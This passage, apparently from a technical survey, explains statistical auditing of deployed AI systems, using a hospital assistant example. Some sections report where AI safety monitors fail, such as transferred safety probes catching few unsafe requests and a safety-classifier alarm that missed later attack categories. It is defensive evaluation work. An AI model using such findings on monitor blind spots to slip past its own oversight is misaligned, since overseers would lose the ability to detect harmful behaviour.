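With an older confidence sequence, random sampling needed 4,021 checks on the Kenyan records, so ATLAS's other features saved far more checks than its choice of records did. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this choice matters least when the groups have similar error rates. Another earlier method, which chose records in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong, typically hadn't reached the target after 5,000 checks. It differed from ATLAS in other ways, so its sampling rule may not be the only cause.

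ATLAS can also count some errors more heavily than others. In the Kenyan records, mistaking cattle for a lion matters more than confusing two common species, because it adds a rare species to the total. The hospital could count a wrong dose as 1 and a misnamed form as 0.1. The tolerance would apply to this weighted score, and the software would send experts dosing questions more often.

Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version, which estimated the diversity of species in the Kenyan records after a median of only 250 checks. Its intervals contained the true value when checking stopped in 96 of 100 runs, but at every look in only 71, so the method could mislead an auditor who used a different stopping rule.

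A claim about future answers needs a wider interval than a claim about the log, because even a fully labelled log is only a sample. *CELEUS* (2026), another method that combines guided sampling with valid stopping, widens its interval on each side by a Hoeffding margin based on the number of answers in the log. With 10,000 answers and half of the hospital's 5% set aside for this margin, the margin is 1.5 points, and labelling more of the log does not reduce it. The margin is valid only if the logged answers are independent draws from the same population as the future ones. In its developers' experiments, CELEUS reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labels than the baselines.

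### Searching for a failing subgroup

Separate certificates for groups such as dosing and transfers won't reveal a failure in a group that nobody thought to test. Zhou and colleagues give a way to search for one. Their null hypothesis, the claim the auditor tries to refute, is that the system's accuracy is at least q in every subgroup containing at least a fraction ε of the cases. They set ε at 5% in their experiments.

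In each round, the auditor chooses a subgroup of at least that size, draws a case from it at random and obtains a label. If q is 90% and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is 70%, each error multiplies wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Five errors in ten answers would bring wealth to 69, well past the 20 needed to report a failure.

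If no subgroup fails, the expected multiplier is at most 1 whichever subgroup the auditor chooses. The chance of wrongly reporting a failure is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor changes subgroups after every label and stops at any time. The guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who handpicks difficult answers, because these may belong to a group that makes up much less than 5% of all answers.

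In the experiments, the auditor was a program that converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. After every label, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict accuracy from these numbers. If predicted accuracy was below q in some 5% subgroup, the program sampled from the worst such subgroup. Otherwise, it sampled from the half of the cases where accuracy could be lowest. The most powerful betting rule estimated the failure rate during the audit and allowed for a period of learning before the program found a bad subgroup.

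Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by simulating systems with a weakness in chemistry. The adaptive program detected the weakness much more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

They then audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across its 28 categories. With q set at 83%, the program learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement, without access to the cases' category labels.

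A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. In Zhou and colleagues' method, a system passes the audit when the evidence refutes a second hypothesis, that from some point within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will choose only failing subgroups. They prove that no valid test can refute this hypothesis with useful power before the mth case, because the auditor might still find a failure in the remaining cases.

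Even then, a pass refutes only a claim about that particular strategy. If the hospital's auditor groups questions by topic, they could easily miss a failure that affects only questions typed in a hurry on night shifts. A pass would rule out failing subgroups only if the strategy were certain to find any that exist eventually, and then only as the budget grows without limit.

In the GPQA experiment, the fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had the chemistry weakness. The adaptive strategies were better at finding a system's worst answers, so they needed many more cases than the fixed plans to pass a system with no weakness. A quick pass may therefore mean only that the auditor was bad at finding failures.

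## Acting on the verdict and auditing again as use changes

In the earlier example, the experts found 15 errors in 200 answers, three too many for a certificate. But that is also too few to conclude, at the same 5% level, that the assistant's error rate is above 10%, which would take at least 28 errors. Any count from 13 to 27 is inconclusive, and an assistant with an error rate of either 8% or 12% would land in that range about 80% of the time.

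With 12 errors or fewer, the hospital can deploy the assistant. With 28 or more, it should reject or repair the assistant. After an inconclusive audit, it can also collect more labels or let the assistant answer only the questions it handles well.

Collecting more labels is the obvious choice if the experts have time. At a true error rate of 7.5%, the earlier planning formula gives about 820 labels for an 80% chance of passing. A second audit gives a bad assistant another chance to pass, so the hospital has to plan for one in advance, either with a betting test or by dividing δ between two stages.

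### Serving fewer cases

An assistant that is wrong too often overall may still be reliable when it is confident. The hospital can set a confidence threshold, show the answers that score above it, and send the other questions to a supervisor. The certificate then covers the error rate among the answers shown, and the hospital should also report the share of questions for which an answer is shown.

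Picking the best of several thresholds on the audit labels has the same problem as picking the best of several versions of the assistant. The auditor can choose one threshold using planning labels and test it on fresh ones, or test every candidate on the fresh labels at a stricter significance level, such as 1.25% each for four thresholds.

Priye and colleagues use a third method, fixed-sequence testing, which often makes better use of the labels. The auditor uses planning labels to fix a list of thresholds, then tests them on fresh labels from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level. The auditor stops at the first failure and deploys the last threshold that passed. For example, suppose the hospital labels 300 fresh answers and finds 36 wrong.

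| Threshold | Answers served | Errors among them | Errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 3 | 6 | pass |
| 0.8 | 180 | 7 | 11 | pass |
| 0.7 | 225 | 13 | 14 | pass |
| 0.6 | 260 | 22 | 17 | fail, stop |

The hospital can deploy the assistant with a threshold of 0.7 and serve 75% of questions, although the assistant's overall error rate is about 12%. If the hospital had tested all four thresholds at 1.25%, it could have allowed only 12 errors at 0.7, so it would have had to use 0.8 and serve 60%.

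The auditor can safely use the full 5% for each test because the order of the thresholds is fixed. Suppose 0.6 is the first threshold on the list whose true error rate exceeds 10%. The auditor can issue a false certificate only if the test at 0.6 passes, which has at most a 5% chance. However, a failure at the first threshold ends the procedure, so the system must serve enough labelled answers at that threshold to have a good chance of passing.

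Restriction can greatly reduce the share of cases a system serves. Priye and colleagues applied it to four existing systems, each with one fixed model, and averaged the share served over ten random splits of the data.

| Task | Accuracy on all cases | Served with at most 20% errors | Served with at most 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% |
| Moderating comments | 89% | 100% | 97% |
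| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 52% |
| Recommending films | 76% | 65% | 32% |

The tool-choosing system was more accurate than the film recommender, but it could serve only about half as many cases at the 10% limit. How much a system can serve also depends on the number of labels and on how well its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### When moving a threshold can't help

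Suppose the hospital rewrites its manual in a new style, and the assistant's confidence falls by 0.2 on every answer. The old threshold now rejects many good answers, but lowering it by 0.2 restores the previous behaviour exactly. Suppose instead that wrong answers have become as likely to score highly as right ones. Raising the threshold then removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the error rate among the remaining answers doesn't change.

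Both problems can occur together, as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* when they moved safety probes between benchmarks. The probes were small linear classifiers that used the internal states of two vision-language models to flag unsafe requests, such as a request to serve the food in a photograph when the food is spoiled. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on either VSCBench or MSSBench, set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless requests, and applied the probes to the other benchmark.

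Probes moved from MSSBench to VSCBench flagged between 55.0% and 79.5% of harmless requests. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples from VSCBench brought the rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 combinations of model, direction and layer. The researchers used the same examples to set and check the threshold, so the rate on new requests could be further from 5%. After the reset, the probes caught an average of only 6.4% to 14.4% of the unsafe requests. Even the best threshold, chosen with the test labels, raised this to no more than 14.8%.

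The AUROC explains why, since it depends only on the order of the scores and moving a threshold can't change it. It was between 0.48 and 0.67 for the transferred probes, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the target benchmark. Those probes caught 34.4% to 88.9% of unsafe requests, but the top of that range is inflated because many MSSBench test cases shared a picture with the training data. When no pictures were shared, the probes trained on the target benchmark caught 29.9% to 41.3%, still at least twice as many as the transferred probes.

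The hospital can use its audit labels to tell which problem it has. With 36 errors among 300 answers, an AUROC of about 0.7 would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful ordering from a random one, but not to choose between two similar scores. If the ordering is close to random, fixing it requires new information. The hospital could give the assistant the current manual, train a new confidence score on local labels, or retrain the model.

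### Checking that a repair is an improvement

A repair can also make things worse. In *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the current model unless an upper confidence bound on the difference in error rates (updated model minus current model) is below zero. This difference depends only on cases where the two models disagree, because their errors cancel everywhere else.

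Suppose a repair changes 600 of the hospital's 10,000 logged answers, and the experts check 100 of those 600 at random. In 60 cases only the new answer is right, in 10 only the old one is, and in 30 both are right or both are wrong. The net gain is 50 of the 100 checked answers, so the repair lowers the overall error rate by about 0.5 × 6% = 3 percentage points. A random sample of 100 from the whole log would have contained only about six changed answers.

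In one of Ariq and colleagues' simulations, the models disagreed on a region containing 1% of the cases. Taking the labels from that region reduced the average margin of error there from 0.581 to 0.032. This took 2,000 labels and a search through about 200,000 unlabelled inputs.

The certificates, which combine labelled source data with target data, are very cautious. On Covertype, a dataset of forest records, they rejected every update. This prevented harmful updates that would have raised the error rate by up to 2.75 points, but a direct audit with 10,000 target labels found small improvements that the certificates had missed.

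An improvement may still not be good enough. If a repair lowers the assistant's error rate from 15% to 12%, the hospital should prefer the new version, but it can't certify either one. The new version needs its own audit, on labels that weren't used in the repair.

### Audited conformal prediction

For classifiers, the deployer can use target labels to learn where the existing model fails, without changing the model. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) randomly divide the target labels into two parts and use the first to train an audit model that predicts whether the existing model's output is right. The audit model's inputs can include the case itself, the existing model's confidence, and the case's distance from earlier training data.

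The audit model's prediction then replaces the original confidence. Suppose a tumour classifier outputs "malignant" with a probability of 99%, but the audit model predicts only a 60% chance that this label is correct. With two possible labels, the revised probabilities are 60% for malignant and 40% for benign.

Zhou and colleagues use the second part of the labels to turn these probabilities into prediction sets, which may contain one label or several. They give each labelled case a score that is higher when the true label looks less plausible. For a target of 90% and 100 cases, the cut-off is the 91st smallest score, and the set for a new case contains every label whose score is no higher. The tumour in the example might get the set "malignant or benign", in which case it would go to a pathologist.

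The sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, averaged over new cases and random calibration samples, however bad the audit model is. But if 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, sets that always contain the true label for easy cases and never for hard ones still meet this target. A second version of the method therefore groups cases by their audit score and guarantees that the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, on average, within each group.

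That guarantee covers the groups the audit model creates, which may differ from the truly easy and hard cases. If g is the share of cases that are truly hard and m is the share of all cases the audit model puts in the wrong group, the guarantee for the truly hard cases is

0.90 − 1.1 × m/g.

With g at 10% and m at 2%, it falls to 68%.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with retraining the classifier on the same labels. In one test, they trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital and applied it to a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another hospital. They used between 200 and 2,000 target labels. Retraining produced prediction sets that were larger than necessary and about the same size for reliable and unreliable cases. The audited sets contained the correct label for unreliable cases more often than the sets from standard conformal prediction did, and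 were about as small on average.

The advantage over retraining is plausible when labels are scarce, because predicting whether a model is right is usually easier than learning the whole task again, but the advantage may disappear with more labels. Zhou and colleagues also say a good audit model is hard to train with very little data, and they offer a test for choosing between auditing and retraining. The hospital's assistant writes free text, so it has no fixed list of labels to form a set from. An audit model could still supply a better confidence score for the assistant's threshold.

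### How a certificate expires

A certificate applies to one system and one population. It lapses at once if the vendor replaces the model, since the labels describe the old model's answers. It can also lapse gradually, even if the software stays the same, as staff begin to ask different questions or the right answers change.

Priye and colleagues simulated both kinds of change with CLINC, a collection of requests that a classifier must sort by purpose. They had certified policies for choosing which requests to serve, with a target of 90% accuracy on those served. When they raised the share of requests that fitted none of the known purposes from 6.25% in the original pool to 30%, accuracy among served requests fell to 75.3%.

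This was a label shift, so reweighting the old labels could correct for it. With the exact weights, accuracy rose to 93.5%, but the system served only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the weights from the requests, the system served 68.7% of them, but its accuracy was 86.7%, below the target.

The conditional shift turned some of the classifier's confident correct results into errors but left the requests unchanged, so reweighting was useless. When the shift affected 5% of those results, fresh labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests served. At 10%, no run produced a certificate.

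A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic was too slow to protect users from smaller changes. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of conditional shifts with a severity of 2.5%. The test corrected for repeated checks, which made it stricter, but the main difficulty is that detecting a small change in an error rate takes many labels.

Old labels can also keep an automated system from collecting new ones. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a controller that chooses between prediction rules and collects labels only when they might change its choice. In a simulation, they reversed which labels were correct but left the predictions the same. Because the controller had so much old evidence, it collected no new labels and kept its old choice. Its accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Giving older labels less weight raised accuracy to 67.66%.

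The researchers then reserved some labels for periodic checks, whether or not the existing evidence looked uncertain. In another simulation with at most 120 labels, the controller recovered within ten batches in 92% of runs after a sudden change and 80% after a gradual one. With 160 labels, the figure for gradual change rose to 94%. A hospital that checks answers only after something looks wrong would have the same problem as the original controller.

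### An automated maintenance loop

Software can link the alarm, the audit and the repair. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, do this for safety classifiers, which label each exchange between a user and a language model as safe or unsafe. They add two small probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones. Each probe uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that a verdict conflicts with the deployer's written policy. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

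The same estimates drive the maintenance loop:

1. A monitor counts how many verdicts have an estimated chance of being correct below 50% or below 95%. It raises an alarm if these counts stay above their normal rates. This step needs no labels.
2. After an alarm, the deployer labels 300 new items from traffic with the same mixture as at the time of the alarm.
3. The software refits the probes on these labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.
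4. A separate set of 300 labels acts as a gate. The repair passes if the share of unsafe items caught is no more than five points below its earlier value, and the share of harmless items blocked is no more than five points above.
5. If the repair fails, the deployer labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four attempts in all. After that, the case goes to engineers, who fine-tune the classifier itself.

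Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama-Guard-3 with ten categories of attack left out of the probes' training. In each of ten runs per category, they raised the share of attack items in the traffic steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median attack share of 11.5%. By that point, roughly 400 attack items would have arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without attacks. A standard test for changes in the score distribution detected the attacks in all 100 runs slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms.

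In the full loop, 79 of 100 drift episodes ended with a repair that passed the gate within the label budget, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for the gate. When the researchers let the audit grow until they ran out of data, 87 episodes passed.

Some of the probes described as "repaired" improved little or not at all. The share of unsafe items caught rose in 44 of the 79 accepted updates, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median gain was 1.4 points. Many of the old probes may therefore have been good enough to pass without an update.

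The gate is also much weaker than a certificate. Its estimate of the share caught has a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance, and the loop does not account for this error. The loop also scores up to four repairs on the same gate labels, which makes it more likely that a bad repair will pass by chance.

Small gates can also reject good systems. In one episode, the software ran 13 audits using 3,720 labels, and none passed. Sandoval and Topcu then fine-tuned the classifier and refitted its probes, and this version passed on a larger set of 2,820 items. The original classifier with refitted probes also passed on that set, so the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary. The original with refitted probes still failed on a new 300-label gate, which contained only 47 unsafe items, so each unsafe item changed the measured share by more than two percentage points.

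The loop's labels come from GPT-5-Nano, a language model that applies the written policy. It agreed with human labels on 93% of items in the dataset used for the loop. It can supply 600 labels overnight, but its consistent mistakes become part of both the repair and the gate. A hospital relying on its own experts would struggle to provide 600 to 1,500 labels after each alarm.

The alarm also misses any change that leaves the counts of doubtful verdicts the same, because it depends on the probes' estimates. If the deployer rewrites the policy but the traffic stays the same, the estimates don't change, even though many verdicts are now wrong. Updating the monitor can also make it miss attacks. After each accepted repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the latest attack category to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. In two of five attack sequences, a later category then raised no alarm, so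 there was no audit and no way to know how much harm it had done.

These tests used only simulated drift, adding one category at a time to recorded English exchanges. The full loop ran on only one classifier and one dataset. The results show that software can connect the steps, but the success rates are a poor basis for predicting how well the loop would work on a hospital's questions.

### When to audit again

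The time between audits should depend on how much harm the deployer will accept before noticing a failure. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 10,000 answers a quarter and its error rate jumps from 5% to 15% just after an audit. By the next quarterly audit, it will have given about 1,000 extra wrong answers. A check every four weeks would reduce that to about 300.

The hospital could combine a small weekly sample with a quarterly certificate. Each week, the experts label 25 answers drawn at random. Every four weeks, they count the errors in the latest 100 labelled answers and investigate if there are ten or more. The table shows how often this rule would lead to an investigation.

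| True error rate | Chance of ten or more errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

At a steady 5% error rate, the hospital would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The rule would catch a large failure quickly but could miss a modest one for months.

After 13 weeks, the hospital has 325 random labels for a new certificate, provided the system and the manual haven't changed. This certificate describes the average error rate over the quarter. If the rate was 5% for nine weeks and 15% for the last four, the average is 8.1%, which is within the tolerance even though the current rate is well above it. The four-weekly checks are meant to catch a recent rise like this.

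If the hospital audits quarterly at a 5% significance level, an assistant whose error rate stays just above 10% has up to a 19% chance of passing at least once in a year. The hospital can keep this chance below 5% by using a 1.25% level for each audit.

Some events should lead to an audit without waiting for the next date.

| Event | What may have changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, its instructions or the document search | The system | Treat the certificate as lapsed and audit the new version before release |
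| The hospital revises its manual | The right answers | Check answers on the revised pages at once, then draw a new random sample |
| A new ward or staff group starts using the assistant | The questions | Label a separate sample from that group |
| Confidence scores, topics or the automatic judge's grades shift | Possibly the error rate | Label 100 random answers that week |
| Staff report a dangerous answer | Possibly nothing, if the failure is rare | Investigate it and search for similar answers, but keep these out of the error estimate |
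| The hospital changes its definition of an error or its tolerance | The claim | Run a new audit under the new rule |

The hospital should give one person the job of telling the auditor about these events, and the authority to suspend the assistant. Revisions to the manual are the most urgent to report, because they may not be detectable from the log.

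## How audit methods are tested

A hospital that audits its AI assistant once won't know afterwards whether the verdict was right. Researchers need many audits with known answers to measure how often a method gives the right verdict. They usually start with domains in which every case has a label, hide most of the labels, and give the method a small labelled sample. They then compare its verdict with the error rate in the cases it didn't see, and repeat this with new samples and new domains.

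*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested methods by hiding part of a set of known results from them. The full set contained pass-or-fail results from 16 model configurations on 880 programming tasks, with five attempts at each task. The average of a configuration's 4,400 results served as its true score. Each method estimated this score from a sample, such as 1,100 results, and gave a 95% interval. The researchers drew 1,000 samples for each configuration and sample size. They recorded the estimation error, the width of the interval, whether it contained the true score, and how many results the method used.

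Testing an audit method requires a precise estimate of the system's true error rate. If 500 labels remain for scoring, an estimated error rate near 10% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether certifying a system measured at 9.5% was a mistake. In Ma and Zhao's audit of selected candidates, a verdict needs about 300 rounds, but they ran 15,000 to measure the true failure rates to three decimal places.

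### Scoring the verdicts

No single measure is enough, because a useless auditor can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | What it counts | How a useless auditor can score well |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Share of bad systems that get a certificate | Never certify |
| Power | Share of good systems that get a certificate | Always certify |
| Interval coverage | Share of intervals that contain the true error rate | Always report 0% to 100% |
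| Estimation error | Average distance between estimated and true error rates | Be accurate only where the verdict is obvious |
| Labels used | Every label the method needed, including for its set-up | Leave out the set-up |
| Harm | Share of domains where acting on the result made things worse | Never recommend a change |

How far a buyer can trust a certificate depends on the share of bad assistants on the market, as well as on the audit's false acceptance rate and power. The exact audit with 179 labels, for example, passes 4.9% of assistants that err 10% of the time and 81% of those that err 5% of the time. If 950 of the 1,000 assistants on the market err just over 10% of the time and 50 err 5% of the time, about 47 bad assistants and 40 good ones will receive certificates. More than half the certificates are then false, even though the audit passes fewer than 5% of the bad assistants.

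*Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning from recorded data, gives a general upper bound on the probability that a certified system is out of specification. The bound is δ divided by the share of audits that end in a certificate. In the example, δ is 5% and 8.7% of audits end in a certificate, so the bound is 57%. A deployer with one audit sample can't measure that share, as researchers can by resampling a large dataset.

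A method can avoid mistakes by certifying very little, so a good report shows how often it certified anything. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) splits its data at random 200 times and reports the share of splits with each of three outcomes: the method issued a certificate and the system met its target on the test cases, the method issued a certificate and the system missed the target, or the method certified nothing and sent every case to a person. Because the splits all come from one dataset, they don't test the method in a new domain.

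The false-acceptance rate also depends on how often the test systems fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines a rule that passes a model if none of 313 prompts produces a harmful output. A model that gives a harmful output on one in 1,000 prompts passes 73.1% of the time, but at one in 100 it passes only about 4% of the time. An experiment that used only models with the 1% rate would make the rule look safe even to someone who needs a limit well below 1%. Researchers should therefore include systems whose failure rates are just above the tolerated limit.

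Averages can hide similar problems with intervals. If a method's intervals contain the true value 99% of the time in most settings and 80% in a few, average coverage may still be close to 95%. Arawjo therefore reports coverage for the worst combination of scenario and sample size as well as the average. Methods that stop early need another check, because their interval has to be right when the auditor stops. *CELEUS* reports how often its interval missed the true value when the audit stopped, and says that this doesn't establish how often the interval was right at every earlier round.

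### Small average errors and wrong verdicts

An estimator can be accurate on average and still get the decision wrong. In this invented example, the tolerance is 10%.

| True error rate | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 1% |
| 9% | 11% | 8% |
| 11% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Average error | 1.0 points | 4.25 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 2 | 0 |

Estimator A is four times as accurate as estimator B, but an auditor using A would reject a system that is within the tolerance and accept one that is outside it. B's largest error is on a system so far outside the tolerance that the error doesn't change the decision to reject it.

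The mix of domains can also distort the average. If the system errs 3% of the time in 95 domains, where the estimate is off by half a point, and 25% of the time in five others, where the estimate is off by 15 points, the estimate's average error is only 1.2 points. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) groups domains by their true error rate, averages within each group, and weights the groups equally, which would raise the figure in this example to 7.75 points.

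The direction of the mistake also matters because only an estimate that is too favourable can lead to a false acceptance, so *ODD* (2025) separately reports the average error for shifts where a method overestimated accuracy. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) groups its results by how much worse the system became, and scores the detection of a harmful shift separately from the size of the estimated error. These distinctions matter because typical errors are large. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the best label-free method was off by an average of 6.53 points over 18 datasets, more than the six-point gap between the hospital's benchmark error and its tolerance.

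### Designing a fair test

If an auditor labels a random sample from the target domain and applies an exact bound, testing the method by repeated sampling mostly checks that the software works. A method that reuses something from other domains, such as a confidence score or a fitted threshold, needs a harder test, on domains that were not used to build it.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts by training on every dataset except one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Developers of an audit method likewise need to choose its features, thresholds and settings without seeing results from the domain they will test it on. If they choose them after seeing results from all the domains, none of those domains still counts as new.

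The labels used to score the auditor should also be separate from the labels it sees. Suppose a domain has 100 labelled cases, the system errs 10% of the time, and the auditor sees 50 labels. The auditor's estimate typically misses the true rate by 4.2 points. If the researchers compare the estimate with all 100 labels, the typical gap is only 3.0 points, because the 100 include the 50 the auditor saw. If they compare it with the other 50, the typical gap is 6.0 points, because those labels add their own sampling noise. That noise makes the auditor look worse than it is, but the researchers can calculate it and allow for it. The programming-task replay could use all 4,400 results as the truth because it treated them as the whole population, as in an audit of a fixed log.

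Synthetic data are useful for testing an audit method because the right answer is known. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method for finding features shared by a model's errors. The paper shuffled the errors among the cases 50,000 times, which broke any real connection between errors and features, so any pattern the method then found was a false alarm. It also simulated real patterns to measure how often the method detected them. With samples as small as those in the paper's audits, the method rarely confirmed a pattern when the error rates of two groups differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

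A test also needs a positive control, a case built so that the method should succeed. If the method fails on it, there is probably a bug. If the method succeeds on it but fails on real data, researchers can look for an assumption that the real data violate.

Finally, researchers should compare the audit with a simpler use of the same labels. *PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) studies a network-security system whose reviewers can check only a fixed number of alerts and other cases. The reviewers normally start with the cases the detector is least certain about. PairAudit proposes replacing part of this queue with cases that look suspicious for other reasons. To test the proposal, the reviewers label pairs of cases, one from the proposed list and one from the part of the queue that list would replace.

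Each pair takes two reviews, and Tao and Jiang count both against the budget. The overall gain is the number of errors found among the proposed cases during the audit, minus the errors that the displaced reviews would have found, plus the gain from the rest of the exchange if it passes the audit. A worthwhile exchange can therefore still lose overall if the displaced reviews would have found too many errors. On average, the audits used about 5% of the budget, and reviewers corrected more errors than with the original queue on all four main tasks.

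### How many domains are enough

Suppose a method is tested in 20 independent domains where the system is bad, and it never issues a certificate. The exact bound for a sample without errors works for domains as it does for labels, so the 95% upper bound on the method's false-acceptance rate across such domains is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

There were no false acceptances in the experiment's 20 domains, but a method that wrongly passes one bad system in seven could also produce that result. Showing that the false acceptance rate is at most 5% would take 59 domains without a false acceptance. If the system is bad in only eight of the 20 domains, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 14% to 31%, because a false acceptance is impossible in the other 12.

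When an audit method is tested in 20 domains, drawing 1,000 samples from each shows more precisely how the method behaves in those domains, but a 21st may break an assumption that held in all of them. Domains that share tasks, models or data sources provide even less independent evidence about how it will behave in a new one.

### Testing a common warning sign

Afrin and Shihab applied most of these requirements to their study of automatic judges whose confidence scores developers adjust on one task and reuse on another. If the judged system's accuracy differs greatly between the tasks, developers may suspect that the adjustment no longer works. Afrin and Shihab tested whether this accuracy gap predicts the failure, and whether the gap can prove that the adjustment has failed.

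The adjustments work on log-odds. A score s has log-odds ln(s/(1 − s)), so a score of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a constant a and adds another constant b, so it can also shift every score up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65. Neither method changes the order of the scores if T and a are positive.

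The study covered eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, programming and summarization, with 40 questions in each. A small language model answered the questions, and 13 judge models estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Each judge provided 8 × 7 = 56 transfers from one domain to another. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters provided 448 transfers, four with 7 to 9 billion parameters provided 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided 56. The first eight judges also scored answers from a second small model, which added 448 transfers and brought the total to 1,176.

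Afrin and Shihab divided each domain's questions into groups of 24 and 16. In the source domain, they fitted the adjustment on the 24 and measured its accuracy on the 16. In the target domain, they gave the auditor 16 labels and used the other 24 for scoring. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. They counted a transfer as harmful if the adjusted scores did worse than the judge's raw scores in the target domain.

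In the 448 main transfers, the accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.55, so the gap may not predict the change at all. If the gap had been computed from the same labels as the Brier scores, the correlation would have been 0.44. This leakage raises the correlation because an unusually hard set of test questions affects both the gap and the Brier scores.

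The interval is wide because the 448 transfers share eight judges and eight domains, so Afrin and Shihab resampled whole judges and whole domains. Treating the transfers as independent would have given an interval of about 0.16 to 0.33 and made the gap look like a reliable warning sign. Their caution seems justified, since the correlation fell to 0.09 with the second set of answers. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 target labels predicted poor performance after adjustment better than the gap did, with both sets of answers.

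### A valid test with almost no power

The study also includes a certificate of failure, which states that an adjustment's calibration error in the target domain exceeds a limit. Its lower bound on that error is

L = A − D − R − 4ε_s − 2ε_t,

or zero if this is negative. A is the measured accuracy gap, D is the change in the average adjusted score between domains, and R is the difference between accuracy and average score in the source domain. The last two terms allow for sampling noise in the source and target labels. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, with

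ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n)),

where K is the number of adjustments under test and n the number of labels.

With six adjustments, δ = 5% and 16 labels in each domain, ε is 0.44. The allowance for noise is six times that, or about 2.7, but an accuracy gap can't exceed 1. So the certificate could never have detected a failure with so few labels, and it rejected nothing in the 2,688 real cases.

Afrin and Shihab then built synthetic populations from the real records, so they knew the true calibration error. Even with 1,024 labels in each domain, the allowance for noise was about 0.33, so A − D − R had to exceed about 0.43 to prove an error above their limit of 0.10. The certificate detected 12.8% of the real failures with 1,024 labels, 2.3% with 512, and none with 256 or fewer. The method was valid, since its lower bound was never wrong at any sample size, but it detected too few failures to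 be of much use.

A result of "no failure found" should be reported with the test's power. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) makes this point about audits that look for benchmark questions in a model's training data. In all nine cases that qualified for the comparison, a standard formula gave only 54% to 86% of the sample size needed. Simulating the actual test gave safer sample sizes, with a power of 78.5% to 92%.

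### Spending the same labels on a repair

A developer could use the 16 target labels to fit a new adjustment instead of using them to look for a failure. The table compares the two methods with different training data, using Brier scores averaged over the 448 main transfers. The raw scores averaged 0.414.

| Adjustment | Data used to fit it | Brier score | Share of transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
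| Temperature | One source domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | All domains except the target | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt | One source domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |

The study's headline comparison is between 9% harm for temperature scaling with target labels and 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the source, so both the method and the data differ. With temperature scaling, target labels reduced harm from 13% to 9%, and the intervals around those figures overlap almost completely. With Platt scaling, they reduced it from 34% to 12%. Target labels seem to matter more for Platt scaling because it is more flexible and can learn more that is specific to the source.

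The result is also less impressive when compared with a judge that gives every answer a probability of 0.5. Such a judge would have a Brier score of exactly 0.25, much better than the raw scores and almost as good as the best row in the table. A large T pushes every score towards 0.5, so much of the benefit may have come from moving very overconfident scores close to 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a better raw score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on other domains made it worse by 0.052, while 16 target labels improved it by 0.052 without harming any transfer, but this is only one judge.

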